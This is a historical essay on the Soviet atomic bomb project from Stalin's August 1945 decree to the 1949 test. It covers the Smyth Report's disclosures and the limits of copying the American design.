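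Point 10 put Vannikov in charge of the Directorate, gave him five deputies, and removed him from his post as People's Commissar of Munitions so that he had only one job. Point 11 barred all other organizations and individuals from interfering in the Directorate's work, or even asking for information about it, without special permission from the State Defense Committee. This protected the project from rival ministries and regional party officials and kept it secret, but it also meant that almost nobody outside could point out a mistake. Point 12 gave the Special Committee ten days to list the research institutes, design bureaus and factories it wanted to take over.

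Under point 13, Beria was to organize foreign intelligence work to get fuller technical and economic information about the uranium industry and atomic bombs, with all the intelligence services placed under him for this purpose. Stalin evidently still wanted details of how to build a bomb, even though Hiroshima had proved that it could be done and he already had a description of the plutonium bomb. The explosion also made that description more valuable, because Beria, who had once suspected a trap, now had public confirmation that his agents had been describing a real weapon.

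### Kapitsa's letters and Stalin's reply

Kapitsa was the best-known scientist on the Special Committee and had spent about twelve years in Cambridge. Molotov later said Kapitsa had been sceptical during the war, but according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, in October 1941 he called the prospects of a uranium bomb promising. In 1945 he quarrelled with Beria.

Kapitsa wrote about a hundred letters to Stalin over his life. Stalin answered two but apparently read the rest. In late 1945, Holloway recounts, Kapitsa told Stalin that Beria was the wrong man to run the atomic project. Because Beria knew no physics, Kapitsa wrote, he was like a conductor who could wave the baton but could not read the score. In a postscript Kapitsa asked Stalin to show Beria the letter, since he meant it as useful advice and not a denunciation. Kapitsa then left the committee.

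Historians also credit Kapitsa with a second argument, that copying the American project would take too long and cost too much, and that the Soviet Union should look for a cheaper method. Holloway's 2018 account of the letter covers only the complaint about Beria. Once Hiroshima had shown that a bomb could be built, it was natural to look for a cheaper way to build one. But the bombing was much weaker evidence for a new method than for the American one. Soviet scientists who copied the Manhattan Project would know that its types of reactors and separation plants could produce a bomb. A cheaper process might fail, and they would find this out only after spending time on it.

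Stalin wanted the bomb quickly, and when he met Kurchatov in January 1946 he told him to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and destroyed much of European Russia, yet officials called the bomb "Problem Number One" in internal documents. Like the American project, the Soviet one pursued several routes to fissile material at once. This was wasteful if one route would have been enough, but it reduced the risk that a single failure would delay the bomb.

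### Proof, power and pressure

Stalin's decision could have been based on any of three changes in August 1945. He now knew for certain that an atomic bomb worked, he had seen what one could do to a city, and the only country that had one was a rival.

Batyuk (2016), in *The Beginning of the Soviet-American Nuclear Race (1945–1949)*, stresses that Moscow took the key decisions only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He also argues that Soviet scientists had an advantage because they now knew a bomb could work, whereas the Americans had started without knowing this. That certainly helped the scientists, but it explains less about Stalin. In the earlier comparison of *p* × *V* with the cost *C*, certainty raises only *p*. If Stalin had thought in July that a bomb had one chance in two of working, certainty would only have doubled *p* × *V*. A tenfold increase would require him to have started at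 one in ten, which is hard to reconcile with the February review and Beria's support for the project that spring. Stalin may have trusted his specialists less than Beria did, but no document shows this.

The cost *C* had also fallen. Until Germany and Japan surrendered, every engineer who joined the atomic project was taken from the war effort. The country still badly needed engineers for rebuilding, but Stalin could now delay a power station without risking defeat. The decree came two weeks after Hiroshima and five days after Japan's surrender, and the end of the war would have made some expansion likely even without Hiroshima.

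The bomb's military power gave Stalin a good reason to want one eventually, but it explains his hurry less well. According to Holloway, Stalin did not expect an American attack, because the United States was demobilizing and its people were tired of war. He expected the next great war in twenty or thirty years, after Germany and Japan had recovered, and he invested in rockets, radar and jet aircraft to prepare for it. In public he belittled the bomb, telling the journalist Alexander Werth in 1946 that it served to frighten people with weak nerves. This was partly a pose, but it fit his policy of showing that threats would not move him.

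In September, Soviet diplomats in Japan compiled eyewitness accounts and press reports from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The cover of their report, the USSR Embassy in Japan's *Atomic Bomb* (1945), carries a handwritten note sending it to Stalin, Beria and others on 22 November, three months after Stalin ordered the crash program. He may have seen other descriptions sooner, but he did not wait for a careful Soviet study of what the weapon did.

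American pressure was a more immediate concern. The victors were settling the borders and governments of Europe and Asia in 1945, and a Soviet bomb built in 1965 would have come too late to help with that. According to The New York Review of Books, Stalin expected the Americans to take advantage of being the only ones with the bomb and dictate the terms of the peace, and he said so to Gromyko. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says that Stalin and his colleagues saw the attack as directed against the Soviet Union because they thought Japan was already beaten. Batyuk similarly argues that Moscow regarded the bomb less as the main weapon of a future war than as confirmation that the Soviet Union was a great power.

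The fear had some basis. In May 1945 Stimson wrote in his diary that the United States held a "royal straight flush" in its dealings with Moscow, and he called the bomb a "master card" of diplomacy. Truman told a former ambassador that he wanted to put off meeting Stalin until July, after the first test. According to Burr, Gar Alperovitz takes this remark as evidence of atomic diplomacy, while other historians deny that the wish to intimidate Moscow had anything to do with the date of the Potsdam conference. Stalin had watched Truman at Potsdam, and Gromyko recalled that the president argued with Stalin more often after learning of the test.

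Most of this account depends on memoirs and on Holloway's reading of Stalin, and no minutes show how Stalin and his colleagues reached the decision of 20 August. The review *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb* objects that Holloway assumes Stalin made every important decision himself and so says little about politics among the leaders. Beria, for example, gained a great deal from the decree. Holloway himself describes him as always trying to extend his control, and some of the decree's sweeping powers may reflect Beria's ambition as much as Stalin's fear.

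On balance, the wish to escape American pressure explains the urgency better than any change in Stalin's view of the physics. Proof that a bomb could be built still mattered, because it made the project harder to oppose. Before Hiroshima, an official who gave steel to the project risked wasting it on something that might never work, but afterwards it was riskier to refuse. Even Kapitsa, who dared to attack Beria in writing, did not tell Stalin that a bomb was out of reach.

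### Britain's committee of 10 August

In Britain, by comparison, the bomb's feasibility was hardly news. The government had decided in 1941 to build one, and British scientists had since worked at Los Alamos. Yet on 10 August, four days after Hiroshima, Clement Attlee set up Gen 75, a secret committee on atomic policy. Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as prime minister two weeks earlier, called it the Atom Bomb Committee and kept its discussions from the full cabinet. Hiroshima evidently made the British government act quickly, even though the government's experts had learned almost nothing new from it about whether a bomb would work.

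The comparison with Britain is imperfect because Attlee had just taken office and would have had to consider the subject soon anyway, and British scientists had drawn up plans for an atomic research establishment in November 1944. Setting up a committee also takes few resources, and the decisions that required more took longer. In December 1945 the ministers approved one reactor for making plutonium, "with the highest urgency and importance", but put off a second because it would take too much scarce labour and material. They did not formally decide to make bombs until January 1947, seventeen months after Hiroshima.

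Britain therefore had the proof and, through its scientists, much of the method, but it did not start a crash program on the Soviet scale. It was poorer than before the war and had no need to fear an American attack. When its ministers did accept the cost, they cited relations with the United States. In October 1946, according to an official who was present, the Gen 75 committee was about to reject a uranium separation plant as too expensive when Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late. Bevin said that no future foreign secretary should have to put up with being talked at by an American secretary of state, as Byrnes had just talked at him. The committee approved the plant.

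## What the United States published: the Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the attack on Nagasaki, the US War Department released an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It gave other governments more information about the bomb than the explosions had. In *The Smyth Report*, Wellerstein (2017) says he knows of no other case in which a government published such a history within days of first using a secret weapon.

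Officials meant to title the report *Atomic Bombs*. They thought this so revealing that they planned to stamp it on the covers just before distribution, but in the rush they forgot. The long subtitle, which described the book as a "General Account" of how the United States had put atomic energy to military use, became the title, and most people called the book the Smyth Report. Anyone could buy it from the government for 35 cents.

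### Why Groves wanted a public account

Smyth chaired the physics department at Princeton and consulted for the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), he recalled that in the autumn of 1943 he discussed a public report with Compton and with James Conant, a chemist who helped run the bomb project. In March 1944 the project's leaders asked him to write it. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, guards sat in the hallway reading detective magazines while he worked.

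Conant and Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, wanted citizens to know enough to debate atomic policy. Groves wanted the report as a way to keep secrets. About 500,000 people had worked on the project, and he feared they would gradually reveal its secrets after the war unless he made clear what they could discuss. They could talk about anything in the report, but in his foreword, reprinted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Smyth Report*, he threatened "severe penalties under the Espionage Act" for disclosing anything else. He also wanted Smyth to name more people. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* that Groves worried scientists who felt overlooked would reveal secrets while claiming their share of the credit.

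On 2 August Groves and Conant spent two hours with Stimson, trying to reassure him that the report would not give vital secrets to the Soviet Union. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, could not see why the Americans wanted to publish. The text alarmed him when he read it, but he came to accept that such a report might be needed to protect the essential facts. Truman approved the release on 9 August. Britain released its own statement on the same day as the American report, and HM Treasury's *Statements Relating to the Atomic Bomb* (1945) reprints it.

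At least one physicist, the Dane Niels Bohr, seems to have stayed within Groves's limits on disclosure. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, claimed in his memoirs that Bohr had helped Soviet intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that Bohr had revealed nothing classified and had done little more than provide the published Smyth Report.

### The rules for what could appear

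Smyth wrote his first drafts largely without regard to secrecy, expecting officials to cut them later. In the spring of 1945 he and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, drew up the criteria for the cuts, and Conant approved them. These were the first declassification rules for atomic information. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, prints the three groups of conditions, which in substance were:

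1. The information (A) is important for a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, or (B) has true scientific interest and would help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists (A) already know it, or (B) could deduce or guess it from what they know, combined with the knowledge that the project succeeded.
3. It (A) has no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, or (B) is something that 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

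According to Quist, information had to meet at least one condition in each group. But the original wording joins the first two groups with "and" and the last two with "or", so an item that satisfied the first group might have needed to satisfy only one of the others. This looser reading fits the published report better, because the report revealed which kinds of plant had worked. That information clearly had a bearing on making bombs, and fifteen people in a college laboratory could not have found it out.

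Condition 2(B) is close to the thesis that the main secret was proof that a bomb could be built. Smyth and Tolman wrote it before anyone had tested a bomb, and they assumed that competent scientists could work out other facts once they knew the project had succeeded. On this view, publishing those facts would reveal nothing that scientists could not deduce from the explosion.

The rule's weakness was that it was applied to each fact separately. For illustration, suppose a rival has to make ten technical choices and has an 80 per cent chance of guessing each one correctly. A competent scientist might guess any one of the answers. But if the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent. A publication that confirms all ten would therefore help the rival a great deal, even though no single answer is much of a secret. Chadwick and the later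 critics could have made the same objection.

### What officials cut and what they left

Smyth described the main cuts in a letter to Oppenheimer in April 1945. He could state the general problem of designing the bomb, but not the approaches to solving it. The nuclear physics could stay, but Groves wanted to exclude the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because the average scientist could hardly repeat that work without materials that would be unavailable.

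The published chapter on the bomb covers critical mass, the heavy casing that holds the core together for an instant, and, very vaguely, a gun that fires one piece of fissile material into another. It does not mention implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb. Wellerstein judges that the report leaves out more than it reveals. It is most detailed on physics, where Soviet scientists needed the least help. Its estimate from 1941 that the critical mass lay between 2 and 100 kilograms can hardly have helped Khariton and Zeldovich, who had calculated about 10 kilograms that year.

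The account of the production routes was more useful. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (Smyth, 1945) has three chapters on the plutonium project and one each on two ways of separating uranium-235. In gaseous diffusion, pumps force a uranium gas through porous barriers, and the slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 pass through more readily. In electromagnetic separation, magnets bend the paths of charged uranium atoms, and the paths of the lighter atoms bend more. The report has no separate chapter on the centrifuge, which the Soviet government had ordered from a Kazan factory in 1942.

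Readers could also estimate the scale of plutonium production. Smyth wrote that the Hanford piles (an early word for reactors) used up only a few grams of uranium-238 and uranium-235 a day for every million grams of uranium in them. Most of the uranium-238 used up becomes plutonium, so a pile containing 100 tons of uranium, the amount Kurchatov had asked to accumulate in 1943, would make at most a few hundred grams of plutonium a day. Anyone planning to build bombs this way could see that they would need hundreds of tons of uranium and a chemical plant large enough to process it.

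The chapters follow the project roughly in order, from the research before December 1941 through the work in Chicago in 1942 to plutonium production up to June 1945. A rival could see that the Americans had first obtained a chain reaction in an experimental pile and then built production reactors. In a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011), Smyth explained that a controlled chain reaction had also seemed necessary to convince military authorities and the more sceptical scientists that the idea was "not a pipe dream". The American government started its program without seeing a bomb explode, but some of its officials had wanted a smaller proof along the way.

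### Road map or common knowledge

Groves guarded details but worried much less about the broad picture. He thought foreign scientists would easily learn from newspapers which methods had produced fissile material and roughly how they worked, and that the real obstacles were in engineering. In December 1945 he told a public meeting in Washington that the bomb was a problem for Americans' grandchildren. When someone objected that almost all the project's scientists disagreed, he replied that they did not understand the problem.

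Critics disagreed with him. They argued that the broad picture mattered more than the details, because anyone who followed it would discover the details along the way. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the project that year, called the publication "a serious breach of security." In late 1952 President-elect Dwight Eisenhower complained that it had given away too much, including the exact locations of the plants.

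Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French scientist in his country's nuclear program, agreed with the critics about the report's value. He thought nothing mattered more to a country starting wide-ranging atomic research than knowing in advance which approaches could succeed, even if it knew only the basic principles. But he thought the Americans had been wise to publish, because silence would have made people eager for information and led to leaks.

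A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania provides some evidence of how far an outline can take capable readers. They had worked on radar and sonar during the war, but not on the bomb. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Penn Exploring Sensitive Topics Fission*, they held seminars to work out the physics behind the Smyth Report and turned their notes into a book, which they submitted for publication in 1946. Security concerns delayed it until 1948, and the physicists agreed to drop their discussion of implosion, a method the censors had removed entirely from the report. They may have picked up the idea elsewhere, and discussing implosion is far easier than making it work. Their example supports the critics on physics but does not bear on Groves's point about engineering.

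Smyth later named two major secrets he had left out of the report. One was the nature of the barriers used in gaseous diffusion. A rival who read the report knew that suitable barriers existed and were worth looking for, but still had to develop and manufacture them. The report's outline saved time mainly in choosing what to build, while the withheld details would have saved time later, in getting the plants to run. If the plants determined how long the whole project took, as Hogness and Groves both believed, the details were probably worth more to a rival that had already chosen what to build. The outline was worth more to a rival that had not yet chosen, since it could lose years on a bad plant.

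### The Russian edition

Soviet officials had the report translated at once. The Russian text was typeset by mid-November 1945, about three months after the American release, and came out on 30 January 1946. Lingua Hiroshima's *Atomnai︠a︡ ėnergii︠a︡ dli︠a︡ voennykh t︠s︡eleĭ*, a catalogue record, lists the state railway press in Moscow as the publisher. The press printed some 30,000 copies, thirty times as many as the US Army's first edition, and many went to scientists and engineers on the Soviet project.

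Kurchatov had been able to share the stolen papers with these readers only as hints, but he could now give an engineer a printed copy of the book, with a foreword by an American general. The book also gave Beria an account of the American project that had not come through his own agents, so his specialists could check the agents' reports against it.

Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn wrote in *The Gulag Archipelago* that he had a copy of the Smyth Report for two nights in a labour camp, the year it was published. Soon afterwards he lectured on it to fellow prisoners in Moscow's Butyrskaya prison, using an empty cigarette pack as a blackboard. One listener was the biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, an expert on the effects of radiation. He had been in prison for a year and knew nothing of the bomb, but he could fill in some of what Solzhenitsyn had forgotten or not understood. Historians treat Solzhenitsyn's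 book with some caution, but if the story is accurate, it is a small example of what the report's critics feared, which was that an expert could reconstruct details from a layman's outline.

The Soviet government used the report as an excuse. When Canada revealed in 1946 that some Canadians had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet military attaché's office, the government replied that the material was not very good and that much the same could be found in published works. According to Time's *Espionage Red Faces*, Moscow cited the "well-known pamphlets of the American Smyth". This self-serving reply is poor evidence of what the spies had delivered.

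### Kramish compares the editions

The Army printed about 1,000 copies of the Smyth Report in August 1945, and Princeton University Press issued a tidier edition in September. Most of the changes were trivial, such as full names in place of initials, but officials also removed one sentence about the reactors at Hanford. In September 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian edition to see how closely the Soviets had read the original.

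The sentence concerned "poisoning". Some fission products absorb neutrons, and enough of them in a reactor can stop the chain reaction. Smyth had written in the August edition that an unforeseen effect of this kind very nearly prevented the Hanford piles from operating. Groves had considered this a borderline secret and allowed it, but someone later reconsidered. The Russian translators named the Princeton edition as their main source, and other details support this, yet the sentence missing from that edition appears word for word in their translation.

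Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet technical specialist had screened the report "in great detail", and that the United States had to treat the warning about poisoning as compromised. A reactor designer who read the warning could leave room for extra uranium to overcome the effect. The warning did not name xenon, the element mainly responsible. In 1962 Smyth gave xenon's neutron absorption as his other example of a major secret that the report had not disclosed. The report had left out the measurement, but its first edition had revealed the existence of the problem.

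Kramish's comparison clearly shows that the translators had more than one edition and checked them carefully. Writers often use this episode to show that deleting a sentence draws attention to it, as the disappearance of fission papers had alerted Flerov in 1942, but the comparison does not establish that. The translators may have begun with the August text and later corrected it against the Princeton edition, which reached bookshops on 10 September, without giving the missing sentence any special thought. The British edition of 1945 also kept the sentence, so a translator could have found it there.

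### Three sources for one bomb

By the end of 1945 the Soviet project was drawing on the explosions, the official account and the stolen papers at the same time.

| | The explosions | The Smyth Report | Espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a bomb works | Proved it | Confirmed it | Predicted it |
| How to make fissile material | Almost nothing | The successful routes, in outline | Data on isotope separation and plutonium |
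| How to design the bomb | Almost nothing | General principles, without implosion | A detailed description of the plutonium bomb |
| Who could use it | Everyone | Everyone who could get a copy | Kurchatov and a few others |

Smyth called Hiroshima "the great disclosure". In 1962 he thought no one could estimate how much other countries had gained from American publications or from spying, but he guessed that neither had mattered much compared with knowing the basic principles and being certain of success. He was not a neutral judge of his own report. He also wrote that the exposure of the spies had removed his last doubts about publishing it, presumably because Moscow already had better information. That argument does not cover countries without spies at Los Alamos. By 1962 Smyth considered a delay of "a year or two" unimportant, but in 1945 Franck and colleagues had counted every year as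 valuable.

The overlap makes it hard to say how much each source helped the Soviet project. If the spies and the Smyth Report both supplied a fact, losing either source would not have delayed the project, so each looks unnecessary when considered alone. Losing both might have delayed it by a year. The same problem applies to the belief that a bomb would work, which Soviet leaders could have drawn from the explosion or, if they had trusted their agents, from earlier intelligence reports.

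The timing suggests that the Smyth Report contributed little to the Soviet decision to start a crash program. Stalin signed the decree creating the Special Committee eight days after the report appeared and about three months before the Russian text was set in type. Someone in Moscow may have read the English version by then, but none of the decree's thirteen points required knowledge of it. The report could have helped much more with the next task, choosing and building the plants.

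## From the decision to the test, 1945 to 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and nine days after Stalin created the Special Committee. The project's leaders had a description of a working bomb throughout, and needed the time mainly to obtain uranium and turn it into plutonium. The dates below come from a specialist at the Russian laboratory that designed the bomb (Chernyshev, 2025) and from *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011).

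| Step | Date | Months since the previous step | Main work in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin creates the Special Committee | 20 August 1945 | – | – |
| Experimental reactor starts | 25 December 1946 | 16 | Finding uranium, refining it, making pure graphite |
| First production reactor starts | 10 June 1948 | 17½ | Building the reactor and supplying its fuel |
| Plutonium extraction plant opens | 22 December 1948 | 6½ | Irradiating the fuel and letting it cool |
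| First plutonium metal | 16 April 1949 | 4 | Chemical separation and metallurgy |
| Test explosion | 29 August 1949 | 4½ | Making the core and preparing the test |

### Finding the uranium

*German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that Kurchatov's laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. The experimental reactor would need about 46 tons of uranium, and the first production reactor about 150. Soviet mines had produced two tons of concentrate in 1944. In 1943 the Soviet Union had bought about 300 kilograms of uranium compounds from the United States through Lend-Lease, the American wartime aid program. Groves allowed the sale because a refusal might have revealed American interest in uranium, and because he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

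The first large supply of uranium came from Germany, and Soviet scientists found it before Hiroshima. In March 1945 Beria suggested to Stalin that special teams search Germany for atomic technology and the people who had created it. Close to forty Soviet atomic scientists went, when Kurchatov's whole laboratory had about a hundred staff. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, learned from a Berlin factory's records that a company had shipped several hundred tons of uranium to an unknown destination. Soviet counterintelligence officers arrested one of the company's managers, who told them after a night of interrogation that the uranium was in a town called Neustadt.

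Germany had about twenty towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. Khariton and Kikoin visited nine without success. In the tenth, they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in a leather tannery's warehouse, in barrels next to barrels of lead. Another team found nearly 100 tons at a factory north of Berlin. Kurchatov reported in 1946 that the searchers had brought back 300 tons of uranium compounds in all.

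Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the German uranium had saved a year. In his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Holloway says this year was saved on the experimental reactor, while Oleynikov says it was saved on the whole project. In Chernyshev's account, Kurchatov told Khariton that the uranium saved "several years" on starting the reactor. One year seems more likely. By the end of 1945, the main mining combine in Central Asia had processed about 10,000 tonnes of ore to get seven tonnes of concentrate. It processed another 35,000 tonnes of ore in 1946, which at the same yield would have added about 25 tonnes of concentrate. Kurchatov might therefore have had enough for the experimental reactor some time in 1947, though the production reactor would still have needed far more.

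In 1946 prospectors found very large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains between the Soviet zone of Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1949 about 73 per cent of the uranium the Soviet Union had accumulated came from Germany and Czechoslovakia. Its total stock was still only a quarter of the American stock, but its supply for that year was 86 per cent of the American supply. Groves had claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled some 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. Holloway explains that Groves's strategy of controlling the supply failed because, once governments made uranium a priority, geologists found it in many kinds of rock.

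Chernyshev argues that a decision to speed up the project before August 1945 would hardly have produced a bomb much sooner, because the country had no uranium. If so, Stalin's wartime doubts delayed the bomb only slightly, and the proof at Hiroshima saved little time by removing them. The project's low wartime priority had contributed to the shortage, but Chernyshev still has a good case, because nearly three quarters of the uranium came from places that the Red Army did not control until 1945. Moscow could not have opened those mines in 1943, whatever it decided.

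### Two reactors

A reactor of the type Kurchatov chose needed very pure uranium metal, and graphite to slow the neutrons down. Nikolaus Riehl, a German chemist from St Petersburg who had produced uranium for the German project, helped set up metal production at Elektrostal, near Moscow. The CIA later estimated that the Germans at Elektrostal had probably sped up the Soviet uranium metal program by six to twelve months. Riehl was the only German to receive the title Hero of Socialist Labour for the 1949 bomb. The graphite also had to be very pure, because even traces of boron absorb too many neutrons, and Kurchatov's laboratory had to develop a way to make some 500 tons of it.

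The experimental reactor, F-1, started in Moscow on 25 December 1946. It had no proper cooling system and could run at high power only in short bursts, but it gave chemists their first useful samples of plutonium and confirmed that this way of producing it would work.

The government had ordered the construction of a plutonium complex in the Urals, now called Mayak, on 1 December 1945, more than a year before that confirmation. Chernyshev notes that the project often began building industrial plants before it had reliable data from experimental ones. This was risky, but much less so for people who knew from the Smyth Report and the stolen papers that the reactors at Hanford had worked. A cautious government without that knowledge might have waited for F-1 and lost a year. The useful proof here was that a production method worked, although the Americans had taken similar risks without such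 evidence.

The production reactor, called A, first sustained a chain reaction on 10 June 1948 and reached its full power of 100 megawatts twelve days later. According to Diakov, it made about 100 grams of plutonium a day. At that rate, producing the six kilograms used in the Nagasaki bomb would take two months. Operators irradiated the first fuel for about 100 days, then left it in a pool of water for 30 to 40 days while its most intense radioactivity decayed. Better information could not have shortened these months, because the production rate depended on the reactor's power and the cooling time depended on how fast the radioactive material decayed.

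Then the reactor began to fail. The aluminium tubes lining its channels corroded, fuel rods swelled, and cooling water leaked into the graphite. After each leak, operators stopped the reactor for up to ten hours to dry the graphite with air. By January 1949 there were so many leaks that they shut it down to replace every tube, and they restarted it on 26 March. Diakov's figure of about three months for this shutdown is more convincing than the year Holloway remembered, which would have run past the August test.

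The shutdown may not have delayed the bomb. Diakov estimates that the reactor made 16.5 kilograms of plutonium in 1948, more than enough for one bomb, so by January progress was probably limited by the chemical extraction of the plutonium. The extraction plant had opened only on 22 December. It delivered its first product to the metallurgical plant in February, and the metal followed in April. The haste harmed the workers. Chernyshev reports that hundreds of people received high doses of radiation during plutonium production, and that half of them were girls and young women.

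The United States started its first reactor in Chicago in December 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, about 31 months later. The Soviet Union took 32 months to get from its first reactor, F-1, to its own test. Soviet engineers knew far more at the outset than the Americans had, but they worked in a poorer country that was recovering from an invasion. These differences may have offset each other. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the engineers' prior knowledge made this part of the work dramatically faster.

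### The slower route through uranium-235

Soviet engineers took even longer to produce highly enriched uranium, although they knew from the Smyth Report which methods worked. The government ordered a gaseous diffusion plant on the same day as the plutonium complex and authorized the start of its first stage in May 1948. The plant did not produce uranium that was 75 per cent uranium-235 until November 1949, three months after the test. Holloway says the project got no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway and Chernyshev may be using different standards, since Chernyshev says engineers fully mastered the process only after further work in 1950, and that the first test of a bomb with enriched uranium came in 1951.

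Kikoin led the work on diffusion, with help from Germans at institutes near Sukhumi on the Black Sea. Beria had first told one of them, the physicist Manfred von Ardenne, that he was to build the bomb itself. Von Ardenne realized that he would never see Germany again if he did, and proposed that his institute work on enrichment while the Russians built the bomb. The Smyth Report had not described the porous barriers the Americans used, and the CIA listed the barriers from Sukhumi among the most direct German contributions to the Soviet program.

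Electromagnetic separation, the other method in the Smyth Report, worked in a pilot plant but produced far too little uranium-235 to supply a weapon. In October 1946 Beria told Stalin that a pilot plant with a 60-ton magnet was producing four or five milligrams an hour. At that rate it would have needed well over a thousand years to make the 64 kilograms in the Hiroshima bomb. The Special Committee wanted an industrial plant that could make 150 grams a day, more than a thousand times as much. The project commissioned the first stage of that plant in late 1950.

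According to Holloway, the first Soviet bomb would have been of the simpler Hiroshima type if enriched uranium had been available sooner.

### Copying the American bomb

Kurchatov had decided in 1943 to concentrate on plutonium, after learning that the Americans had a working reactor. Chernyshev calls this an extremely risky choice at the time. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the bomb Fuchs had described because they were under pressure to build one quickly.

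The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* calls the first Soviet reactor and bomb "almost exact copies" of the American ones. Holloway doubts that the bomb was an exact copy, because copying every part exactly would have cost more. The Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested* says that Khariton's 1946 specification described a bomb structured like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

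Soviet designers copying the American bomb had both details of how to build it and proof that it worked. The Americans had already exploded this design twice, in New Mexico and over Nagasaki. The Soviets soon had a more advanced design of their own, but they used the American one for their first test because they knew it was reliable. If their own design had failed, they would have wasted months of plutonium production and might have been imprisoned.

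On paper, the government pursued two types of bomb. The USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946), a resolution that Stalin signed on 21 June, ordered both from Design Bureau No. 11, the new weapons laboratory under Khariton and its administrative chief, Pavel Zernov. It refers to the bomb as a "jet engine", with S-1 using "heavy fuel" (plutonium) and S-2 "light fuel" (uranium-235). The bureau was to have S-1 ready for a ground test by 1 January 1948 and S-2 by 1 June 1948. Air-dropped versions were due by 1 March 1948 for S-1 and 1 January 1949 for S-2.

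The annexes show what a crash program in a ruined country involved. Stalin let the Interior Ministry start building the laboratory without an approved design or budget and submit the bill afterwards. The state was to supply three meals a day for the staff, up to 5,000 technical books, and 1,000 metres of silk.

Khariton's staff checked the stolen description in experiments, many of them on models of the bomb, that used more than 100 tons of explosives. They did so because the agents' reports could contain mistakes or planted errors, and because Soviet factories had to make the parts from their own materials. Many of the scientists also believed that the results Kurchatov shared came from another Soviet group, so they had no reason to treat those results as the record of a successful bomb. Checking took up some of the time that copying saved, but an unverified description would have been a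 poor basis for using the country's first plutonium.

The design bureau was small compared with the workforce building the plutonium complex, which Chernyshev puts at 45,000. In 1947 the bureau had 1,285 employees, including 36 researchers and 86 engineers or technicians. It designed the bomb while the plants were being built. A late design could have delayed the test, but even if Khariton had finished a perfect design in 1947, he would have had to wait until 1949 for plutonium.

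### Missed deadlines and 600,000 people

The original plan of 1945 called for a test in 1947. The June 1946 resolution moved the date to 1 January 1948. On 9 January 1947, Stalin met the Special Committee and the leading scientists in the Kremlin to hear about their progress. The leaders had to revise the schedule again, and Beria had to write to Stalin that they could not meet the dates. According to Chernyshev, no one was harshly punished.

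The test came about two years later than first planned. Holloway thinks Kurchatov had been too optimistic. Kurchatov knew that a bomb would work, which methods could produce one, and roughly how the Americans had built theirs, but he still misjudged how long Soviet industry would need. Americans found the test alarmingly early because their intelligence analysts had not expected a Soviet bomb until 1953. The scientists who had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need three to five years were right.

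Few Soviet scientists had the right training. At the end of 1945 the main physics institutes had just over 340 physicists, about 140 of them working on nuclear questions, and only about a hundred people worked in radiochemistry. The government set up special university faculties, which were sending the project 760 graduates a year by 1949. It also offered extraordinary rewards. A decree of March 1946 promised a million rubles and the title Hero of Socialist Labour to whoever led the development of a proven way to make plutonium.

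Official figures for 1951 put the total workforce at over 600,000, according to Holloway. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants, the plutonium complex and similar places. Chernyshev gives a total of 63,208 for the same year, but his figure for the builders of the plutonium complex is more than two thirds of that total, so he probably leaves out most of the miners and construction workers.

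Many of these people were prisoners. For the Central Asian mines, officials picked convicts from various camps who had experience in mining, chemicals or technical work, including some who had returned from forced labour in German factories. By one estimate, 70,000 prisoners built the plutonium complex, well above Chernyshev's count of all its builders.

According to figures for 1951, about half the workforce was prospecting for uranium or mining it, and another third worked in construction. Engineers could use stolen papers to learn what to build and perhaps avoid some wasted construction, but miners still had to extract just as much ore for each ton of uranium.

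### The test and Beria's doubts

Beria distrusted his scientists long after Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible. When the F-1 reactor started, he asked, "Is that it?" and wanted to know how he could be sure it was running. At the plutonium complex, he asked the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov how he knew a piece of metal was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was. Beria replied that someone could have heated it, so Alexandrov suggested Beria stay all night and see that it did not cool.

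Each nuclear plant had a secret police officer who acted as Beria's representative. One of them told Khariton at a banquet that he would be amazed how many letters came in denouncing him, but that the officer believed none of them. Khariton was an easy target because he had a Cambridge doctorate and a mother in Jerusalem. Beria protected scientists, including Jewish ones, as long as they stayed useful. Holloway doubts a story, told after the test, that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case it failed, and then turned it into the list of awards by replacing "execution" with "Hero of Socialist Labour". Nobody has found such a list.

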